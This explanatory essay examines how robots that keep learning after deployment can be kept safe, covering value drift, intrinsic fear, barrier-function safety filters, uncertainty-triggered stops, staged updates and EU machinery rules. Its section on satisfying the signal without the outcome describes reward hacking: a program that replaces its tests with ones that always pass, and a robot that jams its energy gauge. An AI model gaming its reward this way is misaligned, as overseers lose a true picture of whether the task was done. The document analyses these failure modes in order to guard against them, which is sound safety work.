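A robot that sets its own goals needs far fewer judgements from people, but it may spend a week learning something they have no use for, such as how curtains move. *Purpose for Open-Ended Learning Robots* (Baldassarre et al., 2024) addresses this problem with the concept of a purpose, which is what designers or users want from the robot. The robot represents the purpose in general terms as "desires" and forms specific goals that serve those desires in its current surroundings. For example, if the purpose is a tidy kitchen, the desire might be that things are where they belong, and one goal might be that the blue cup is in the left cupboard. The robot still explores by itself, but it concentrates on what might help with its desires.

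The advantage is that the desire can stay the same when the family buys new cups or moves house, and only the goals have to change. Baldassarre and co-authors acknowledge that somebody still has to make sure the desires match the purpose, and that the robot has to work out which concrete goals would satisfy a desire and choose between desires that conflict. Matching desires to purpose is the old problem of reward design at a more general level. A robot might satisfy "things are where they belong" by stopping anyone from taking a cup out. Yang (2023), in *Utility Theory based Cognitive Modeling in the Application of Robotics*, lists formalising and quantifying motivation among the field's significant challenges, and describes building hierarchies of goals for open-ended learning as an open problem.

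### Satisfying the signal without the outcome

Every value signal stands for something else, and an agent can sometimes produce the signal without the thing it stands for. The forum post *Reward Function Design* gives the example of a program that earns points when its code passes a set of tests. It can get a high score by replacing the tests with ones that always pass.

Bodily needs don't prevent this, because a robot has access to its body only through sensors. The earlier agent with a homeostatic reward has a drive of 1,600 when its energy level is 60. If it recharges fully, it earns 1,600 points, but then loses some as the battery runs down again. If it knocks the gauge so that it sticks at 100, it earns the same 1,600 points and never loses any. Under the homeostatic reward formula, a stuck gauge is therefore the best possible outcome until the battery runs out.

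Lifelong learning makes such accidents more serious. A robot with frozen weights might knock its gauge once and carry on as before, but a robot that learns would receive a large reward and become more likely to do it again. Adding a second, independent gauge or putting the sensors out of the robot's reach would help. Neither fully solves the problem when the reward signal is a person's approval, because the robot has to be able to influence that approval.

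### How learned values drift

Even if the reward signal stays accurate, the agent mostly acts on what it has learned to expect. In an actor-critic agent, the learned value function is used to evaluate a plan before any reward arrives. *Reward Function Design* points out that training makes this function approximate the true reward, but that the two differ in situations unlike those in training.

Frequent experience corrects many such errors. If a robot has learned to value the corner where its charger stands and someone moves the charger, the robot will value the corner less after a few visits without a charge. But because of the hot stove effect, the robot can't correct its errors this way for things it avoids, and some of those are the things about which an error would do the most harm.

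Suppose a robot's network gives "drive towards the stairs" a value of -10, so the robot never goes near them. Every update about something else also changes this value slightly, because the situations share weights. If each update shifts it by 0.001 in a random direction, the typical total shift after n updates is 0.001 × √n, so a shift of 10 takes about 100 million updates, or 58 days at 20 updates a second. If every shift went upwards, it would take only 10,000 updates, or just over 8 minutes. Real networks will fall somewhere between these extremes, but a test in the first week would miss the slower drift. Replaying old examples of stairs would counteract it, as with other kinds of forgetting.

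In *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (2024), simulated entities modify their own reward functions while they learn, without outside intervention. This might help an agent whose inherited values are out of date, but it also removes the fixed standard for measuring drift. In a simulated ecology, survival can serve as that standard, but a household robot could change its values in ways that keep it running well and don't help the household.

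### Open to learning, open to steering

If values come from experience, whoever controls the experience can influence the values. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025) offer a way to measure this influence in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*. They define an agent's plasticity as the influence of its observations on its actions. At each step, they calculate how much the observations so far reduce uncertainty about the next action, beyond what earlier actions already reveal, and then add up these reductions.

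For example, suppose a user says "stop" or "go" at random and the robot always obeys. Each instruction then carries one bit of information into the robot's actions. If the robot obeys nine times out of ten and does the opposite otherwise, each instruction carries about 0.53 bits. If the robot ignores the user, each carries zero. The definition covers only behaviour, so even a robot with frozen weights has some plasticity in this sense if it reacts to what it sees. Abel and colleagues note that one could instead measure the influence on the agent's internal state, which would be closer to learning.

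They define empowerment as influence in the other direction, from an agent's actions to its later observations. They prove that an agent's plasticity equals the empowerment of its environment. If the environment is another agent, each agent's plasticity equals the other's empowerment. So an owner can steer a robot exactly as much as the owner can teach it.

The measure doesn't distinguish the owner from anyone else. A stranger's voice, a misleading sticker and a faulty sensor all reach the robot as observations. A designer therefore can't make a teachable robot that strangers can't retrain just by choosing the right total amount of plasticity. The robot has to be influenced by some observations and not others, and it needs a way to tell them apart.

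Abel and colleagues also prove that plasticity and empowerment can't both be at their maximum over the same period. Their sum has an upper limit, set by the number of possible observations or the number of possible actions, whichever is smaller. With two actions, the limit is about 1,000 bits for 1,000 steps. If an agent's observations contribute 900 bits to its actions, its actions can contribute at most about 100 bits to its observations in the same period, though the agent can alternate between learning and control. They illustrate this with a mouse in a row of rooms. In the room at one end, a light flickers at random, so the mouse gets new information at every step but controls nothing. In the room at the other end, the mouse has a lever that controls the light completely.

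A very teachable robot can still be harmful. Bits measure how many different outcomes an agent can bring about, not how much they matter, and one bit is enough to determine whether a gas tap is open. As Abel and colleagues discuss, the definition also gives every agent zero plasticity in a fully deterministic environment, even an agent that learns a great deal, because nothing it observes could have been otherwise. So to test steering in practice, people would have to vary the instructions they give.

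### What learning removes and what it moves

An agent can learn what particular objects are worth, so its designer does not have to specify this. Nobody told Ackley and Littman's creatures that plants are good, and a robot can learn where each cup belongs. A search over reward functions can also find useful intermediate values, such as a mild dislike of thirst, that a designer would probably get wrong.

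Each of these methods still needs something to define what counts as success. In evolution, this is the fitness measure, or the conditions under which simulated creatures die. When a robot learns from people, it depends on whom the robot listens to and what those people can see. With bodily needs, it depends on sensors and set points, and with purposes, on how well the robot's desires express what its users want. These are usually easier to specify than a complete list of good and bad things. But learned values, unlike a written list, can change without anyone editing them, so someone has to keep checking that they still refer to what they were meant to.

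## Can a robot that keeps changing be kept safe and approved?

People who check a robot's learned values may find an error only after it has done harm, and some harm can't be undone. The forager could survive six bad contacts with green, but a robot that learned about lift shafts this way would not survive its first fall, and nobody would let it learn by trial and error how hard it can grip a child's arm.

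Even a robot that survives rare accidents has trouble learning from them. Suppose a shortcut saves a minute but causes a serious injury once in 10,000 uses. The robot has about a 50% chance of taking it 6,900 times without seriously injuring anyone, and each of those trips would strengthen the habit.

### Agents that forget disasters

An agent that has learned to avoid a disaster can later forget how. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues showed this in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (2016) with deep Q-networks, which estimate the long-run reward of each possible action and usually choose the highest. In a simple game they designed, a player walks on a hill whose positions run from 0 to 1, and each move takes her about 0.01 to the left or right. Her reward at each step equals her position, so it is highest near 1, but she falls off if she goes past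 1. The network quickly learned to avoid the edge. With further training, it began to move right wherever the player was, and she kept falling off.

The network forgot that the edge was dangerous because it had learned to avoid it. Once the old falls had dropped out of its replay buffer, nothing corrected its estimates for the edge, so they drifted like those of the robot that never goes near the stairs. Lipton and colleagues compare such an agent to a self-driving car that has to hit a few pedestrians occasionally to remember that it shouldn't. A harsher penalty for falling doesn't solve this, because the network forgets the penalty too. Storing every experience would hardly help. If 10 of 10 million stored experiences are falls, and each update draws 32 experiences at random, a fall comes up about once in 31,000 updates.

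Their remedy, intrinsic fear, adds a second network that estimates how likely each situation is to end in disaster within a set number of steps. After a disaster, the agent stores the last few situations before it in a "danger" memory and the earlier ones in a "safe" memory. The second network trains on equal numbers from both. Because disasters are rare, the agent can keep all the dangerous examples for good. The first network then learns from a reduced target:

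target = reward + best expected future reward - fear factor × probability of disaster

The fear factor in the hill game was 40, so a 5% probability of disaster subtracted 2 points, twice the highest reward possible in one step.

All the agents with intrinsic fear stopped falling off the hill within 14 runs. In a second task, balancing a pole on a cart, Lipton and colleagues had to extend the warning to cover the last 20 steps before a failure, because with a shorter warning some agents recognised the danger only five steps ahead, too late to save the pole. In three Atari games, the agents with intrinsic fear scored more points than ordinary ones, but in Seaquest they lost about as many lives.

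Lipton and colleagues also prove a limit on how much reward the agent can lose because of the fear, though not on the number of disasters. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy is in danger at most 1% of the time, the average loss per step is at most 1% of the fear factor. This limit is 0.005 with the factor of 0.5 they used for the Atari games, but 0.4 with a factor of 40.

For a robot, the main weakness is that the danger memory starts empty, so the agent has to go through some disasters, and something has to label them as disasters. Engineers could build in this knowledge by filling the memory beforehand with simulated falls or other robots' accidents. *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (2025) continues this line of research and cites a study that uses a fear-based reward as a barrier function, a tool that engineers more often use to override a learner from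 outside.

### A fixed layer over the learner

A safety filter checks each command before it reaches the motors and replaces any unsafe command with the closest safe alternative. According to *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), this works with any controller design, so a robot can keep changing its weights while the filter checks its commands.

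Engineers often build the filter from a control barrier function, h, which measures how far the robot is from danger. It is positive in safe states, zero at the boundary and negative beyond it. *Ergodic Control and Controlled Diffusion for Robot Learning* (2026) sets out the condition that every command must meet. In its simplest form, with a positive constant c, it is

rate of change of h ≥ -c × h

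The robot may therefore approach danger, but it has to slow down as it gets closer. Suppose h is the distance to a staircase minus a margin of half a metre, and c is 1 per second. At 2.5 metres from the stairs, h is 2, so the robot may approach at up to 2 metres per second. At 1 metre the limit is 0.5 metres per second, and at half a metre it is zero. If curiosity makes the learner head for the stairs at 1.5 metres per second from 1 metre away, the filter cuts the speed to 0.5 metres per second. The filter doesn't change the robot's speed when it moves away from the stairs.

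As long as the condition holds, a robot that starts in a safe state stays in one, whatever the learner has learned. But the proof assumes accurate sensors, a correct model of how the robot moves, and at least one permitted command at every moment. A heavy robot that can only brake gradually needs a barrier that accounts for its speed, because one based on distance alone would make it brake too late.

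Somebody also has to define h in advance, so the dangers must still be preprogrammed. A barrier around the stairs doesn't protect the robot from lava that its designer never thought of. Some dangers, such as spilling the contents of an open bag, are hard to express as a distance. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) discusses filters that use a learned model of what the cameras see. One of them prevented spilling but also stopped the robot from lifting the bag. A learned filter is only as reliable as its training, so it gives up some of the certainty that made filters attractive.

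Overriding a learner can also interfere with its learning. *Ergodic Control* points out that a filter makes an exploring robot cover its surroundings less well, and recommends including the safety condition in the robot's planning. Otherwise, the robot might never learn that stairs are dangerous, because the filter always intervenes first, and it would not know to avoid them if the filter failed.

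### Practice in simulation

A simulated robot can fall down the stairs 10,000 times without breaking anything, so simulation is the obvious place to learn about harms that a real robot couldn't survive. But what works in simulation may not work in the real world. The beetle robot's fixed networks walked well in simulation but barely moved the real machine. A robot also can't practise with hazards that the simulator's designers didn't foresee.

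### Robots that stop when they are unsure

*“Self-reflective” robot recognizes its limitations* (Technical University of Munich, November 2026) describes how Ralf Römer, Angela Schoellig and their team use a VLA that assesses whether it can do the task it has been given. If it is unsure, the robot stops and waits for a person, who works through the movement with it and so provides new training data. Römer says that concentrating on these situations can reduce the amount of training by up to 20%. That figure is a best case for saved effort, and it doesn't measure how often the robot carries on when it should have stopped.

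*CLARE* (Römer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that stores each new skill in a small set of added weights, called an adapter, as in LoRA. For every new task, it also trains small networks to reconstruct the internal signals typical of that task. During use, the robot activates the adapters linked to whichever of these networks reconstruct the current signals best, so nobody has to tell it which task it is doing. After a real arm had learned five tasks in turn, it succeeded in 64% of attempts on average, compared with 40% for a robot trained with replay. The CLARE robot showed no overall forgetting but put a moka pot on the stove in only 3 of 10 attempts, so a robot that remembers its skills may still not be good enough at them to be safe.

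A robot's uncertainty is difficult to measure. One measure is how much its possible actions vary, but they can also vary because the robot has several good options. A robot that could pick up a cup equally well by the handle or the rim has two very different actions available, but no reason to stop. Another measure comes from training two networks on the same task and comparing how much their outputs differ. *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) compares measures of both kinds in simulation, using the Munich group's published code. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that a separately learned estimate of uncertainty gave a better balance between success and requests for help than variation in the actions did.

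None of this guarantees that a robot will recognise an unfamiliar danger. A robot most needs to stop when conditions are unlike those in training, but *LM-X* (2026), which trains a robot's network to estimate its own uncertainty, warns that the estimate doesn't certify safety in those conditions.

Even a good detector would also cause many unnecessary stops. Suppose a robot makes 1,000 decisions a day, one of which is beyond its ability. Its detector catches 90% of such cases and raises a false alarm in 1% of the others. The robot stops about 11 times a day, ten of them needlessly, and the detector misses a real problem every ten days on average. *INSIGHT* (2025) argues that asking for help both solves the immediate problem and provides training data, which makes a false alarm less wasteful. But people who receive ten false alarms a day may stop checking carefully.

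Designers must choose in advance how unsure the robot has to be before it stops its task, and what it should do then. It can stand still beside an unfamiliar drawer, but standing still is a bad response halfway down a staircase or while holding a pan of burning oil.

### Updates that people can test and undo

Developers can also separate learning from acting. The robot works with frozen weights and records its experience, and a copy of the network learns from the recording. The developers test the copy, install it on a few robots first, and return to the previous version if something goes wrong. Adapters make it easier to go back. In Römer and colleagues' system, removing the newest adapters and the networks that select them restores the previous version exactly. Developers would still have to retest the robot's old skills after every addition, because the robot might activate a new adapter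 in an old situation.

Testing takes a lot of time, however. Ruling out a failure rate of one in 1,000 with reasonable confidence takes 3,000 trials. At two minutes each, those trials take 100 hours, so testing weekly updates would occupy a test robot for 100 of the 168 hours in every week.

Much rarer failures can get through a trial release too. Suppose an update causes a serious accident once in 10,000 hours of work. A trial on ten robots for 100 hours each has only about a 10% chance of revealing the problem. If the company then installs the update on 10,000 robots, it can expect about one accident per hour of operation. Going back to the old version prevents further accidents but doesn't undo earlier ones. The tests are also fixed in advance, and they cover only failures somebody thought to test for.

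### What an approval covers

Test results no longer apply once a robot has changed its weights, which is a problem for regulators. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), addresses part of this problem. It replaces a 2006 directive and, according to EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency, applies from 20 January 2027.

According to the European Parliament's summary, six categories of machinery will need third-party assessment, and two of them involve learning. One is safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensure safety functions. The other is machinery with such systems built in. The manufacturer cannot approve these on its own and needs a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has put forward and that has no role in making, selling or using the machines it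 assesses. If a notified body later finds that a machine no longer complies, it must require corrections and can withdraw its approval.

These categories depend on what the learning part does. A safety function is meant to reduce a risk, and its failure could increase that risk. A robot that learns better ways to fold shirts but relies on a fixed person detector for safety would therefore seem to fall outside both categories, while a detector that keeps learning would fall inside. This gives manufacturers a reason to let the robot learn its task but keep the safety layer fixed. The distinction is harder to make for a VLA that uses the same network to fold shirts and to keep its arm away from people.

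The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving behaviour". In an industry blog, Cristal Standards (2025) describes considerable debate about the term and warns that it may cover more than technologists expect. A narrow reading covers only components that keep learning after installation, but a broader one could include a detector that was trained in the factory and then had its weights frozen.

The regulation also limits the learning itself. Manufacturers must set the limits of the safety functions in their risk assessment, and a machine must not change its own settings or rules, even while learning, in ways that could create a hazard. A self-evolving machine must stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times. A robot that sets its own goals would have difficulty staying within a defined task.

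Later changes may need less scrutiny than one would expect. The regulation counts a change as a "substantial modification" only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it and it creates or increases a risk in a way that calls for new protective measures. A manufacturer that plans for its robot to learn could argue that the resulting changes are not substantial modifications. Many household robots may fall outside the regulation, because it excludes domestic appliances covered by the EU's rules for electrical or radio equipment.

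In 2026 the European Union amended its rules so that machinery no longer falls directly under the detailed requirements for high-risk systems in the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. The amendment, whose text appears in *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, does not change the regulation's list of categories or the third-party assessment. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) says that no harmonised standards for AI in machinery are available yet, although the general safety requirements still apply.

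Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* objects that this leaves workers without AI-specific protection for two years. Its example is a forklift whose automatic brake fails to recognise a colleague, and no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault. The worry about missing detail is reasonable, but the transfer to the Machinery Regulation did not cause the delay. The same amendment postponed the AI Act's own requirements for AI in products to August 2028, so they wouldn't have protected workers any sooner.

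Industrial robots also have an international safety standard, ISO 10218, last revised in 2025. One part covers the robot, and the other covers the complete installation, where someone has to assess the hazards of the actual job. Safety functions such as a monitored speed limit or a minimum distance from people reduce these hazards. If a robot learns a smoother way to stack boxes within the same limits, the assessment should remain valid. But if it learns to pick up a blade that it used to leave on the bench, the assessment no longer covers all the hazards, even if the speed limit still works.

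van der Zwaan (2026) concludes that manufacturers will have to check their software continuously throughout a machine's life. He works for a company that sells software-testing tools, so he has an interest in this conclusion, but a single test clearly isn't enough for a machine that changes.

### The case for freezing and the case against

People who want to freeze a robot's network at deployment have good arguments. The robot remains the same as the one engineers tested, and investigators can rerun the same network after an accident. Strangers can't retrain the robot, and its values can't drift.

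But a robot's surroundings and body can change. Römer and colleagues mention household robots that must operate a newly bought appliance and assistive robots that meet patients with unfamiliar ways of moving. Even a fixed safety layer can become unsafe without any change to its code. A robot travelling at 1 metre per second stops within 25 centimetres if its brakes slow it by 2 metres per second every second. If worn brakes manage only half of that, it needs 50 centimetres. A safety margin of 40 centimetres that was enough when the inspector approved the robot is then too small.

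A possible compromise is to let the robot tighten its own limits immediately but require a person to approve any loosening. If its brakes seem weaker, it increases its safety margin. If they seem stronger, it reports this and waits for approval, since the cause may be a faulty sensor. The drawback, a version of the hot stove effect, is that every false alarm makes the robot more cautious, so after a year without a review it might hardly move.

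How long a robot can safely wait for a tested update depends on how fast its surroundings change. In a warehouse that changes its layout twice a year, freezing the robot between updates seems clearly better than letting it keep learning. A care robot that has to wait months for an update may harm a patient who grows weaker every week. The studies of learning robots described here measured success rates and forgetting, but did not compare injuries caused by frozen and learning robots. To make that comparison, investigators would need to know which version of its weights each robot was running when an accident happened.
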